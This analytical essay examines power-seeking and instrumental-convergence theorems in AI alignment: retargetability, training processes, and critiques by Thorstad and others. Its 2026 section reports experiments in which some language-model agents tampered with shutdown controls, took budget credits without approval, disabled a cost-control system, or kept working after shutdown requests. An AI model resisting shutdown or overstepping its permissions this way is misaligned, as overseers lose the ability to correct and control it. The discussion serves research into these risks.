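Changing what counts as an outcome can reverse the prediction, as in the Montezuma's Revenge example, where the agent dies unless it first goes down. Suppose that going down gives access to 20 different final screens, that all the rewards are different, and that the agent maximises reward.

| Rewards attach to | Options that involve dying at once | Options that involve surviving | Share of each orbit in which the agent dies at once |
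|---|---|---|---|
| the first action | 4 | 1 | 4/5 |
| a sequence of three button presses | 100 | 25 | 4/5 |
| the final screen, the same for every death | 1 | 20 | 1/21 |
| the final screen, different for each fatal action | 4 | 20 | 1/6 |

The game and the decision rule are the same in every row. With rewards for final screens, the factor in favour of survival is 20 when all deaths look alike and 5 when they don't.

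Rewarding longer sequences of actions doesn't help. There are 125 sequences of three button presses, and a fifth of them start by going down. Buttons pressed after death have no effect in the game, but they still produce different sequences, so dying doesn't reduce the number of options. Survival gives an advantage only if the agent's goal depends on what its actions bring about.

Even a goal about final states may not give an agent a tendency to stay alive. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Turner what would happen if every game of Pac-Man ended at the same "game over" screen. Turner answered that an agent that maximises average reward would then have no such tendency, because early and late deaths lead to the same final state. Filan objected that smart agents would not behave like this, which suggests that such far-sighted agents are a poor model of them. Turner agreed and proposed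 looking instead at agents that discount the future slightly, so that what happens before the end also counts.

Turner suggested that if the agents that tend to seek power are those that grade outcomes, it may be safer to build agents that grade actions, for example by choosing whichever action a human would approve of most. Filan questioned whether the two are different, since people may approve of an action because it serves their goals, in which case predicting their approval amounts to grading outcomes. Turner replied that such an agent is also limited by what people can think of, and people don't know how to carry out the most extreme power-seeking plans. This reply depends on the agent's limited knowledge as well as on what it grades.

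To apply the theorem to a real agent, we therefore need to know what its goal is about.

### Choices that power cannot rank

Tarsney asks whether a better definition of power could predict what an agent will do in every choice, even if we know nothing about its final goals. The framework is more general than a Markov decision process. An agent chooses between situations, each of which gives access to a set of outcome lotteries, and it maximises expected utility. We draw its utility function from an unknown distribution and assume only that:

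- permuting the outcomes leaves the distribution unchanged,
- every region of possible utility functions has some probability, and
- the agent almost certainly cares about some outcomes more than others.

In this framework, a convergent instrumental goal is a ranking of situations such that, for every distribution, the agent is at least as likely to choose a higher-ranked situation as a lower-ranked one, and more likely if the ranking is strict.

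Some notions of power amount to having more options. If one situation offers every lottery that another does and some more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first extends the available lotteries in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will even accept a small risk to reach it. Survival fits the weaker pattern if a surviving agent could always do nothing and get the same result as if it had died. Free information also fits, since the agent can ignore what it learns.

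An action that offers a relabelled copy of another action's options, plus one more, is not always more likely to be chosen. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives three outcomes with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), and going down gives a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The first lottery available after going down is the upper lottery with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped, and the second is extra. But the agent goes up when it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, and down when it prefers outcome 2, so going up and going down are equally likely.

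No ranking that covers every pair of situations can be a convergent instrumental goal. The proof uses two situations, which take this form when there are three outcomes:

- **Protection:** the agent rules out one outcome and gets each of the other two with probability 1/2.
- **Promotion:** the agent picks one outcome, which it gets with probability 3/5, and gets each of the others with probability 1/5.

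Suppose the best outcome has utility 1, the middle one *m* and the worst one 0. Protection is then worth (1 + *m*)/2 and promotion (3 + *m*)/5, so the two are equal at *m* = 1/3. An agent with *m* close to 1 is easy to please and prefers protection, because it mainly wants to avoid the worst outcome. An agent with *m* close to 0 is hard to please and prefers promotion, because only the best outcome has much value to it.

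A symmetric distribution can make nearly all agents easy to please or nearly all of them hard to please. For any ranking of the two situations, some permitted distribution makes the agent more likely to choose the lower-ranked one.

The example also shows a limit of retargetability. Permuting the utilities changes which outcome the agent wants to rule out or promote, but it doesn't change *m*. The agent therefore chooses protection throughout every orbit with *m* above 1/3 and promotion throughout every orbit with *m* below 1/3. No permutation can redirect it from protection to promotion or back, so it is not retargetable in either direction. We can still predict how often it chooses each if we know more about the distribution. For instance, if we draw the three utilities independently and uniformly, the agent chooses protection two thirds of the time.

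### When near-absolute power is available

Tarsney argues that the gaps in the ranking matter less for an agent that has a good chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No situation is better for an expected utility maximiser, whatever its goals. Expected utility changes smoothly with the available lotteries, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive.

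Suppose we add a third situation to the example, in which the agent gets the outcome of its choice with probability 0.98 and each of the others with probability 0.01. This situation is worth 0.98 + 0.01*m*, which is always more than promotion, and more than protection unless *m* exceeds about 0.98. With independent uniform utilities, the agent chooses this situation, the most powerful of the three, 98 per cent of the time. The exceptions are agents that find two outcomes almost equally good and care mainly about avoiding the third.

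The prediction weakens if gaining power is risky. The better an agent's prospects without power, the less risk it will accept to get it. Suppose the agent can try for absolute power but gets its worst outcome if it fails. An agent with *m* = 0 would accept up to a 40 per cent risk of failure, because the best it can do otherwise is promotion, worth 0.6. With *m* = 0.5 the limit is 25 per cent, and with *m* = 0.9 it is 5 per cent.

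How much instrumental convergence can predict therefore depends partly on what the world will be like. Tarsney expects it to be most informative about agents whose superhuman abilities give them a real chance of near-absolute power. It may reveal little about agents in a world like today's, where many parties hold some power and none can hope to control everything. Seeking power in such a world is usually risky and rules out some things an agent might want, such as a quiet private life.

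## Training processes as retargetable procedures

The decision rules in the Pac-Man examples take a utility function and choose an outcome directly. With a trained agent, developers instead choose a reward function, a learning algorithm uses it to adjust a policy over many trials, and the finished policy makes the choices. Turner and Tadepalli treat the whole training run as the decision procedure, with the reward function as its parameter and a probability distribution over trained policies as its output.

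Suppose training on a reward function produces a skilled Pac-Man policy in 70 per cent of runs and a clumsy one in the other 30 per cent. The skilled policy always reaches a fruit. The clumsy one reaches a fruit half the time and otherwise dies to the ghost. Then p(B | θ) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, and p(A | θ) = 0.15. Here, retargetability is a property of the training process, so a process can be retargetable even if nobody can redirect a finished policy.

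### A criterion for training

Turner's post on satisficers gives a sufficient condition for training processes. Let B contain *n* copies of A under the involutions φ₁, …, φₙ, and let U be a set of utility functions that is closed under permutation. Let f(X | **u**) be the probability that training on **u** produces a policy that does something in X, accounting for the random starting point and everything else that varies between runs. If

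f(A | **u**) ≤ f(φᵢ·A | φᵢ·**u**) for every **u** in U and every *i*,

then most utility functions in U favour B over A by a factor of *n*.

If we exchange the rewards of A and one of its copies, training must lead to the copy at least as reliably as it led to A before. Turner's example is a simulated robot that receives more reward the further it moves along the x-axis. If training reliably produces robots that run along x, rewarding movement along y should just as reliably produce robots that run along y.

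As with the decision rules, the inequality allows a bias towards B. The criterion requires less symmetry from the environment than the theorems about optimal policies do, because training depends only on what the agent encounters, while an optimal policy depends on the whole environment. If the agent trains only on the first 50 steps of a game, an asymmetry at step 60 cannot affect the result.

The inequality covers only A, so the argument is incomplete for factors above 1. It works if every trained policy ends in A or B, because A is then favoured only when its probability is above one half, and the copy's probability is also above one half after the exchange. Two copies cannot both exceed one half under the same reward function, so different exchanges give different reward functions. If policies can also end outside both sets, two copies might each have a probability of 0.4 under one reward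 function, and different exchanges could give the same reward function. We can complete the argument by also assuming that exchanging the rewards of A and one copy never makes another copy less likely.

### Five slot-machine arms

Turner and Tadepalli prove retargetability for the learner with five slot-machine arms, where arm 1 is in A and the other four are in B. Each arm's reward is fixed, and the learner keeps an estimate of it. On most trials the learner pulls the arm with the highest estimate, but with probability ε it pulls one of the other four at random. After each pull, it replaces its estimate for that arm with the reward it received. Training ends after *T* trials and produces a policy that always pulls the arm with the highest estimate.

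One pull is enough to learn what an arm pays, so the learner misses the best arm only if it never tries it. It pulls any given arm with probability at least ε/4 on each trial. If arm *i* is strictly the best, then

p({arm *i*} | **u**) ≥ 1 − (1 − ε/4)^*T*.

With 100 trials and ε = 0.1, the bound is 1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 0.92. (If exploration could also land on the arm the learner already prefers, ε/4 would become ε/5 and the bound would fall to 0.87.)

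This makes training 4-fold retargetable from A to B. Training favours arm 1 only when arm 1 is strictly the best. Swapping its reward with that of arm 2, 3, 4 or 5 makes the other arm the best, and the learner then settles on that arm with probability at least 0.92. No reward function can give two arms such a high probability, so the four swaps produce four different results.

Turner and Tadepalli allow any initial estimates, but the parts of their proof that rely on symmetry work only if all five arms start with the same estimate. Suppose the estimate for arm 1 starts at 0 and the others start at −100, while arms 1 and 2 both pay 5 and the rest pay nothing. The learner settles on arm 1 early and has an 8 per cent chance of never trying arm 2. If it breaks ties at random, the final policy pulls arm 1 with probability 0.08 + 0.92/2 = 0.54. Training therefore favours arm 1 over the others,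 and swapping the rewards of arms 1 and 2 changes nothing. Of the ten arrangements in this orbit, four favour arm 1 and six favour the others, which is far short of four times as many.

Equal initial estimates remove this problem and make the 92 per cent unnecessary. The learner then treats all the arms alike, which makes it equivariant, so Turner's criterion holds with equality for any number of trials. Even a useless learner that gets a single trial and sticks with whatever arm it happened to pull satisfies the definition, because it ends up in B four times out of five.

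### Two actions in a trillion

Turner also describes an environment in which training does not treat the outcomes alike. An agent has a trillion actions. Two lead to chocolate, half of the rest to candy, and the other half to a hug. Let A = {candy} and B = {chocolate, hug}, so that B contains two copies of A.

A learner of the same kind as before, with 100 trials, ε = 0.1 and equally low initial estimates, has at most a 100 × 2/10¹² chance, or one in five billion, of ever trying one of the two chocolate actions. In practice, it learns to pick the better of candy and hug. If the utilities are 10, 5 and 0 in some order, an optimal policy picks candy in two of the six arrangements and something from B in the other four. The trained policy picks candy in three and the hug in three, so the factor drops from 2 to 1.

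Training fails the criterion when we swap the utilities of candy and chocolate. When candy is worth 10, training leads to candy with a probability of about 99.7 per cent. After the swap, it should lead to chocolate at least as often, but it almost never does.

With unlimited trials, the learner would find the chocolate, after about five trillion trials on average, and the factor of 2 would return. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that, under rather mild conditions, a procedure that converges to one with a tendency towards B will show the same tendency after some finite time. The conditions would have to exclude some simple cases, such as a Pac-Man learner that, after *t* steps of training, cannot distinguish utilities that differ by less than 1/*t*, and that goes to the ghost when all three look the same. If no two outcomes have exactly the same utility, this learner converges to a maximiser.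 But after any finite number of steps, the utilities in some orbits are still too close together for it to distinguish, so it always goes to the ghost in those orbits. The "most" relation has to hold in every orbit, so it fails at every finite time.

### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli's largest example is Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player needs a key to get out of the first room. They compare staying in that room (A) with leaving it (B), under two kinds of reward.

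In the first version, the reward depends only on the screen at step 1,000, and the designer can assign any number to any screen. Some screens can appear only if the agent has left the first room. These far outnumber the rest, because they include other rooms and many more combinations of points and items. An agent that maximises this reward is *n*-fold retargetable towards the screens that require leaving, where *n* is the number of those screens divided by the number of other screens, rounded down. If 1,000 screens were possible without leaving and 500,000 only after leaving, *n* would be 500.

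The proof must also cover an agent that leaves, comes back, and ends on a screen it could have reached by staying. Its last screen counts towards A even though it left. The probability of leaving is therefore at least the probability of ending on a screen from B, and the probability of staying is at most the probability of ending on a screen from A. Both inequalities favour leaving, so the factor still holds.

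Rewards of this kind would look like random noise to a person. In the second version, the designer sets only four numbers, the values of a key, a sword, a torch and an amulet, and the agent receives the total value of what it holds at the end. In the first room it can finish with the key or with nothing. Elsewhere it can finish with a sword, a torch or an amulet. Swapping the key's value with each of the other three gives a factor of 3 in favour of leaving. (Turner and Tadepalli state the result for all values, but their proof ends with positive ones.)

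For positive values, a factor of 3 is an underestimate. Turner and Tadepalli note that an agent that can explore three further rooms can finish with both a sword and a key. If both items have positive value, having both is always better than having the key alone, so a perfect maximiser never stays in the first room. Swapping the key and sword matters for a learner that can find either item but cannot finish with both.

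Actual learning algorithms may not find the items at all. DQN, a 2015 algorithm that trains a neural network to estimate the value of each action, scored zero on this game in published tests. Turner and Tadepalli infer that it never reached the first key. If so, every reward it received in training was zero, whatever values the designer gave the four items. Changing those values would have made no difference to training, so DQN would stay in the first room for all of them, as the stubborn procedure always goes to the ghost. (A score of zero is slightly weaker evidence than this needs, since an agent could touch the key now and then during training without learning to collect it.)

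Go-Explore, published in 2021, explores much better and solved the game. Turner and Tadepalli expect it to be highly retargetable because it can discover many final inventories and remember how to get back to them.

| Procedure | Retargetable from staying to leaving? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser, any reward for final screens | yes, by the ratio of the two numbers of screens | proof |
| Maximiser, values for four items | yes, 3-fold | proof |
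| Learner that can explore three more rooms | yes, 1-fold | informal argument |
| DQN | no | inference from a published score |
| Go-Explore | probably | expectation |

Turner and Tadepalli ran no training experiments, so they did not test how swapping the values of two items in this example would affect what a trained policy does.

### Are better algorithms more retargetable?

Turner and Tadepalli conclude from the contrast between DQN and Go-Explore that better reinforcement learning algorithms tend to be more retargetable. A reward that the agent never receives cannot influence its policy, so the agent's exploration limits what rewards can train it to do. For example, if Montezuma's Revenge gives a reward of 1 only for the starting position, any reasonable algorithm will learn to stay there. If the game instead gives that reward only at the end, only an algorithm that explores very well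 will learn to get there.

Turner makes a similar prediction about the building game Minecraft, although the theorems do not strictly cover it. In this example, agents are rewarded for ending up in one particular patch of land within a million blocks of the start. After weak training, agents will wander near the start wherever the reward is. After strong training, most rewards should produce agents that first tame a horse or find the Nether, a region where each block travelled counts for eight in the ordinary world.

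These examples support a narrower claim, that an algorithm must be able to reach B before a reward can direct it there. Beyond that, a more skilled algorithm isn't necessarily more retargetable. The bandit learner is 4-fold retargetable after a single trial, when it has learned almost nothing. And an excellent algorithm that could only produce room-cleaning robots would still produce them if other tasks were rewarded.

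Better exploration doesn't always favour survival either. In the maze with one cherry and three ghosts, a learner that knows only the cherry and one ghost dies in half of the arrangements, and one that finds all three ghosts dies in three quarters. Exploration favours survival only when most of the outcomes it uncovers require the agent to survive, as in Montezuma's Revenge.

### Reward is not necessarily the goal

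In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner distinguished the reward used in training from the trained system's goal. Many algorithms make an action more likely in similar situations if it leads to high reward, but nothing in the process guarantees that the policy will pursue reward in situations unlike those in training. Turner later wrote that the mistake of treating reward as the agent's goal was very strong in the 2021 paper on optimal policies and weaker in the 2022 paper on retargetability.

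Suppose developers train a Pac-Man agent in mazes where the fruit is always on the right and the ghost is always on the left. If they reward fruit, the agent may learn to seek fruit or just to turn right, which earns the same reward in training. Suppose they reward the ghost instead, and the agent learns to turn left. The training process is retargetable in these mazes because changing the reward changes which way the agent turns, even if the agent never learns to seek fruit, ghosts or reward.

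The theorem still applies despite this caveat, because it only requires that changing the reward changes what the policy does. But retargetability in the training environment may not carry over to another one. In a mirror image of the maze, for example, the agent that learned to turn right runs into the ghost, and the agent trained to seek the ghost finds the fruit. To predict what trained agents will do after deployment, we need to know how changing the training reward affects their behaviour in the deployment environment.

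Turner and Tadepalli suggest one way training could be retargetable. A highly capable agent might come to pursue goals that it represents internally, and different rewards might train different goals into it, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would presumably change their priorities. Turner and Tadepalli call this idea speculation, and their prediction that advanced training will mostly produce power-seeking policies depends on it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) extends Turner's caution to the power-seeking theorems in general and treats it as an open empirical question whether today's leading systems internally represent shutdown as undesirable.

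### Trained agents in 2026

In 2022 Turner and Tadepalli wrote that training an agent to complete a task was not yet dangerous, because the agent could not stay active against its designers' wishes. Reinforcement learning agents of the time could not learn the complex sequences of actions this would require.

This description no longer fits. By late 2026, agents built on language models write and deploy software, browse the web and carry out long series of steps for users. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office-like computing tasks, and the models completed 98.9 per cent of them when the approved route was open. Some tasks also made it possible to tamper with shutdown controls, and some agents did so. The tasks took place in small simulated workspaces without live users, and resisting real designers would be much harder. Still,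 unlike DQN, the agents did not have to discover every action by trial and error, because they were built on language models that already had extensive knowledge of computers.

The experiment tested when agents take such shortcuts. In one task, a cloud service was about to run short of budget, and the agent could take credits from another team without the required approval. In another, the agent had to preserve a training run that a cost-control system was about to terminate, and could disable that system. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran every model three times on each of eight versions of every task, for a total of 1,680 runs, and scored the runs mainly by the final state of the files and services. Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

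Each version of the tasks changed one feature. These comparisons each cover 210 runs per version:

| What changed | Shortcuts before | Shortcuts after |
|---|---|---|
| The approved route became impossible | 1.9% | 17.6% |
| A permitted shortcut became useful | 0.5% | 8.1% |
| The rule against the shortcut became vague | 1.9% | 6.7% |
| The task became critically important | 1.9% | 1.9% |

Agents took the shortcut more often when it helped them finish the task, which suggests they did so partly for instrumental reasons. But Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues point out that the experiment cannot establish convergence across different final goals, because it changed how useful the shortcut was while keeping each task's final goal the same.

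In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) studied the training process. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer, for example by running code against tests, and rewards the correct ones. The researchers gave the same 76 prompts to 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open language model, saved at different points in its training. The prompts described situations in which an AI might evade shutdown, copy itself or deceive people. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether each response showed instrumental reasoning.

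The share of such responses was 25.0 per cent after training on example answers and 38.2 per cent after further training on preferences between answers. During RLVR, it stayed close to 38 per cent for the first 175 steps, peaked at 46.1 per cent at step 200, and fell to 11.8 per cent by the end. Alparslan and colleagues describe an early rise followed by a fall, but most of the rise came before RLVR began. The peak is uncertain because a second judging model agreed with GPT-4o on only 55 per cent of the responses at that step.

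The evidence for the fall is stronger. Between the first version and the last, 13 prompts stopped producing instrumental reasoning and 3 started to, which would be unlikely if changes in either direction were equally probable. In a larger model from the same family, the rate fell from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent. So more reinforcement learning did not make these models express more instrumental reasoning, at least in written answers to hypothetical situations. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because when the reward depends only on whether a mathematical answer or a program is correct, gaining resources or avoiding shutdown does not make more rewarded outcomes reachable.

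Shutdown tests come closer to varying the assigned goal. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted requests to stop into records of 150 different coding and terminal sessions and gave seven models a way to check that each request came from a trusted operator. The models failed to comply in about 1.9 per cent of 63,000 tests. If wanting to finish a task were enough to make an agent resist shutdown, the models should have failed to comply often on most of the tasks. But the assigned task is only part of what drives these models, since developers also train them to follow instructions.

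Uncertainty about the request greatly increased non-compliance. When Biyani and colleagues left out the means of checking it, non-compliance on the terminal tasks rose from 11.7 to 47.5 per cent for Qwen 3.8 27B and from 0 to 23.0 per cent for Fable 5. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes a similar pattern in an earlier study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, in which three of thirteen models kept solving maths problems after a shutdown warning in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. In a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, three leading models stopped resisting altogether once the instructions explained how to shut down.

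None of these experiments permutes a training reward, so none tests Turner's criterion directly. A direct test would be to train the same starting model several times, swapping the rewards of particular outcomes between runs, and compare which outcomes the resulting policies reach. Turner proposed doing this in simulated environments with a variety of reward functions. If reasonable changes to the reward did not redirect the policies, any instrumental convergence in those environments would have to come from something other than the retargetability of training.

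## Does a majority of parameter settings predict what a real agent will do?

The theorem about retargetable procedures counts parameters, but a real agent has only one. Suppose most of each orbit favours B. To conclude that a particular agent will probably seek power, and that this would be bad, we need three more premises:

1. The agent's objective is about as likely to be any one member of its orbit as any other.
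2. The symmetries behind the count hold closely enough in the agent's environment and training.
3. Choosing from B gives the agent a kind of power that harms people.

### How even the draw must be

The first premise does not have to hold exactly. Suppose no member of an orbit is more than *c* times as likely as any other, and let *p* be the probability of the least likely member. If *a* members favour A and *b* favour B, those that favour A have a total probability of at most *acp*, and those that favour B have at least *bp*. An *n*-fold retargetable procedure has *b* ≥ *na*, so the odds in favour of B are at least *n* to *c*. Leaving out ties, the parameter favours B with a probability of at least *n*/(*n* + *c*):

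| | *c* = 1 | *c* = 10 | *c* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n* = 2 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.002 |
| *n* = 500 | 0.998 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| *n* = 1,000,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

When *n* is large, the tendency can persist despite a good deal of bias towards A. In the Pac-Man maze, where *n* is 2, a designer who is ten times more likely to pick each utility function that favours the ghost reverses the tendency. If *n* were 500, the same bias would hardly matter. The outcome depends on how strongly designers and training favour the parameters that lead to A, and whether that bias grows as fast as *n*.

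### Simple objectives

People write reward functions for distance travelled, games won or boxes moved, rather than giving every state an arbitrary number. Most permutations of such a reward look like noise. One limitation Turner listed is that the theorems do not account for how people would express reward functions in practice.

Suppose an agent can end at any of 100 positions along a line, and position 0 is shutdown. If the rewards all differ, shutdown is best in 1 per cent of each orbit. But if the designer uses only rewards that rise steadily or fall steadily along the line, and is equally likely to use either, shutdown is best half the time. Only two of the 100! arrangements of any given set of 100 rewards are of this kind, so a count over the whole orbit doesn't show how often shutdown is best under the rewards the designer uses.

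Structure can also strengthen the tendency. If every plausible objective is to collect as much as possible of something the agent can get only while it is running, they all favour staying on. Turner made a similar argument about the early results. Ordinary reward functions add up over time, so an agent that has found a way to earn reward can keep using it, and therefore gains from keeping itself safe. This may well be right, but it depends on what simple rewards have in common, not on counting permutations.

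The second proof about Montezuma's Revenge partly addresses the objection. In that proof, the designer sets only the values of four items, and Turner and Tadepalli still get a factor of 3 in favour of leaving the first room. So the tendency does not depend on rewards that look like noise.

But the reply applies only to a limited range of cases. The factor is 3 because three of the four items lie outside the first room. If three were inside instead, an agent that could finish with only one item would have a factor of 3 in favour of staying. The proof also treats the four values as interchangeable, but a designer may have good reason to value the key most. And the proof doesn't cover objectives with parts that nobody would swap. If the designer adds a penalty for leaving that is larger than the value of everything the agent could carry, the agent stays in the first room under all 24 arrangements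 of the item values.

Turner gives a more contrived example of such a part. Suppose a green pixel appears exactly when the agent seeks power, and the designer always gives zero utility to any history that contains one. We would then know enough about the objective to stop expecting power-seeking. Turner considers relying on this kind of knowledge risky, since alignment is hard largely because people do not know the consequences of the objectives they specify.

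### Goals that fit the training

Training also rules out many goals, and the excluded ones might be exactly those that lead to power-seeking. The shutdown result of Krakovna and Kramar addresses this possibility, because it counts only reward functions that fit the agent's training. To turn the count into a prediction, they assume that the agent learns one of these goals and that each is equally likely. (This requires some limit on the size of rewards. Multiplying a compatible reward function by ten gives another compatible one, so without a limit the set is infinitely large and has no even distribution.)

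They illustrate the set with an agent trained to play the game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the end. The goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" both fit that training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

They show that if the agent faces a new situation with *n* suitable recurrent states, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals lead it to avoid shutdown. As the discount rate approaches 1, *n* rises to the total number of recurrent states the agent can reach.

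In many cases the probability of shutdown is far below this limit, because the agent collects the shutdown reward only once. Suppose the agent can either shut down or move in one step to any of three states and stay there for good. The discount rate is 0.9, and the rewards for shutdown and the three states are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Staying in a state is worth ten times its reward, so shutdown is best only if its reward is at least ten times each of the others. The probability of this is 1 in 4,000, but the theorem guarantees only that it is at most 1 in 4. If the agent collected the shutdown reward at every later step, as it does for terminal states in the 2021 paper, the probability would be exactly 1 in 4.

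The assumption that no reward is negative matters just as much. Suppose shutdown has a reward of −5 and the only other state where the agent can stay has a reward of −4. Shutting down gives a total reward of −5, while staying on gives −40. Swapping the two rewards changes these totals to −4 and −50, so the agent still chooses shutdown. In the example with three states, letting rewards range from −1 to 1 raises the probability of shutdown from 1 in 4,000 to about 1 in 8.

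Krakovna and Kramar answer the objection that training would remove the goals that favour B, at least for situations quite unlike training. Good behaviour in familiar states doesn't show what rewards the agent assigns to states it has never seen. But drawing those rewards evenly assumes that training doesn't affect how the agent values new states, and trained systems do generalise.

Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, takes an example of this from another essay. A neural network learned four-digit addition from 992 of 100 million possible problems. There are 19,999 possible sums, so a function picked at random from all those that fit the 992 answers would get only about one in 20,000 of the other problems right. The network still learned to add numbers that were not in its training problems. Turner suggests counting settings of the network's weights instead of functions,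 because some evidence suggests that training finds a given function about as often as random weights would produce it. But nobody understands network weights well enough to make that count for shutdown.

Turner had already raised a similar objection in an online exchange with Krakovna. In one experiment, a network was trained to steer a mouse through mazes in which the cheese was always near the top right corner. Almost none of the reward functions compatible with that training would make the mouse go to the top right, or look for cheese, in new mazes. Turner predicted that the mouse would do both, because training had reinforced both, and it did. Krakovna accepted that the set of compatible reward functions does not predict how a network generalises. But she expected whatever motivations the agent learned to still lead to some power-seeking, since power helps with so many of the things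 that training rewards. Her reply relies on instrumental convergence in general and no longer uses the figure of *n*/(*n* + 1).

They also disagreed about whether a trained network has a reward function. Another participant pointed out that the network need not contain one, as long as its behaviour is consistent with maximising one. Turner replied that people can nearly always find one that fits after the fact, and that what matters is whether assuming one predicts behaviour in advance.

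### One mistake or many

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad objects to the first premise, arguing that hypothetical rearrangements of an agent's values have no effect on its behaviour. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. Most rearrangements of these values favour something other than shutdown, but the agent acts on the values it has. The rearrangements matter only if the agent could easily have had those values instead.

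Thorstad gives the example of choosing between helping an old lady across the street, valued at 1, and robbing her, valued at −100. Different parents or a different upbringing would not easily have swapped those values. If blackmail and murder are also options, many more rearrangements of the values favour crime, but Thorstad is hardly more likely to commit a crime.

In terms of the bound *n*/(*n* + *c*), this amounts to saying that *c* grows along with *n*. Whether it does depends on how an agent's values go wrong. Suppose an agent could bring about 500 harmful outcomes or let itself be shut down, and compare two simple models of its training:

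- **One shared mistake.** Training teaches the agent a single concept of harm that covers all 500 outcomes. It fails 1 per cent of the time, and the agent's values are then arbitrary. The agent prefers some harmful outcome to shutdown with a probability just under 1 per cent, and adding more harmful outcomes cannot raise this above 1 per cent.
- **Many separate mistakes.** Training has to teach the agent about each outcome separately, and each time there is an independent 1 per cent chance that the agent ends up valuing that outcome above shutdown. The agent then prefers at least one of them to shutdown with a probability of 99.3 per cent.

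Thorstad's example of the old lady is of the first kind. Krakovna and Kramar's even draw is closer to the second, because it assigns a value to each new state independently at random.

Thorstad supports the first model by pointing to language models, which already make moral judgments much as people do. GPT-4o, asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, refused and explained why. This is weak evidence about what agents will do, because an obviously monstrous proposal is easy to refuse in conversation. In the experiments with office tasks, some models took forbidden shortcuts when nobody had asked them whether they would.

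In an earlier version of this argument, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) wrote that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build AI systems, so they show at most that those people must use some judgment. Turner could accept this, since his post on satisficers concludes that we either have to know very well what we are doing or should use processes that are hard to get wrong. On this reading, the count of parameter settings shows how much designers have to get right, and we need other evidence to judge how often they will succeed.

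### When the symmetry is only approximate

The second premise matters because real environments rarely contain the exact copies that Turner and colleagues' theorems assume. Turner expects the tendency to hold despite small irregularities, and suspects that we can also ignore events that trained agents almost never encounter.

For a maximiser, we can prove part of this. Suppose A contains a single lottery and B contains near-copies of it, each of which we could turn into an exact copy by moving at most a share δ of its probability. Let R be the difference between the highest and lowest utility. Moving a share δ of the probability changes a lottery's expected utility by at most δR. Now take any utility function under which A beats everything in B by more than 2δR:

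1. The exact copy is worth at most δR more than its near-copy in B, so A beats the exact copy by more than δR.
2. The swap exchanges the values of A and the exact copy, so the exact copy now beats A by more than δR.
3. The near-copy is worth at most δR less than the exact copy, so it also beats A.

Each swap therefore redirects every utility function that favours A by more than 2δR. A similar calculation shows that different swaps still give different results, so each of these utility functions has *n* others of its own that favour B. The tendency can fail only when utility functions favour A by 2δR or less.

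In the example where A is one outcome for certain and B contains two gambles over the other two outcomes, suppose the utilities range from 0 to 10. If the gambles have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, δ is 0.01 and the margin is only 0.2. If the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, the margin is 6. With those probabilities and utilities of 10, 9 and 0, A never leads by more than 3.7, which is below the margin, so the result does not apply, and A wins in most of that orbit.

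This result supports Turner's view for small irregularities, but these irregularities can add up. If two options differ by 0.1 per cent at each step, their outcomes may differ by up to 9.5 per cent after 100 steps and 63 per cent after 1,000. The result also covers only maximisers, and a learner may almost never find some of the outcomes that an optimal agent would choose, as the example with a trillion actions showed.

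### Symmetric environments and indifferent agents

An exact symmetry in the environment can also lead to a wrong prediction. Thorstad imagines replacing an agent's shutdown state with Dreamland, which the agent can never leave and which consists of a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep in various ways. If Dreamland is large enough to contain copies of all the agent's other options, the 2021 theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

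Suppose the agent could stay in any of three states outside Dreamland or 100 inside it. If all 103 states have different rewards, the best one is in Dreamland in 100 out of 103 cases. Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorem face a dilemma. If they accept the prediction that the agent will choose Dreamland, the danger has an easy fix, since we can give agents a Dreamland. If they answer that a sophisticated agent would see all the Dreamland states as much the same, they give up the kind of counting they used to predict shutdown avoidance.

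The better reply is to accept the second option and count only the differences that matter to the agent. If the agent values every Dreamland state equally, there are four distinct endings, and Dreamland is best in a quarter of cases, the same share as a single shutdown state. The theorem still applies, but to permutations of four values instead of 103.

Under this reply, however, we cannot calculate *n* from a map of the environment alone. In Montezuma's Revenge, the ratio of screens outside the first room to screens inside it gives a large factor only for an agent that may care about any difference between two screens. The factor is 3 for an agent that only cares about items.

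### From keeping options to taking control

Even if the first two premises hold, the theorems are about choosing from a larger option set. Thorstad argues that the case for existential risk needs a much stronger claim, that many kinds of intelligent agents would probably pursue certain aims so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The paper calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The theorems show at most that agents tend to avoid shutdown and to put themselves in a good position to achieve their goals. An agent could do both to help people, drink green tea or save the whales. Shutdown avoidance also enters the argument later, to explain why people could not simply switch off an agent that was already trying to disempower them.

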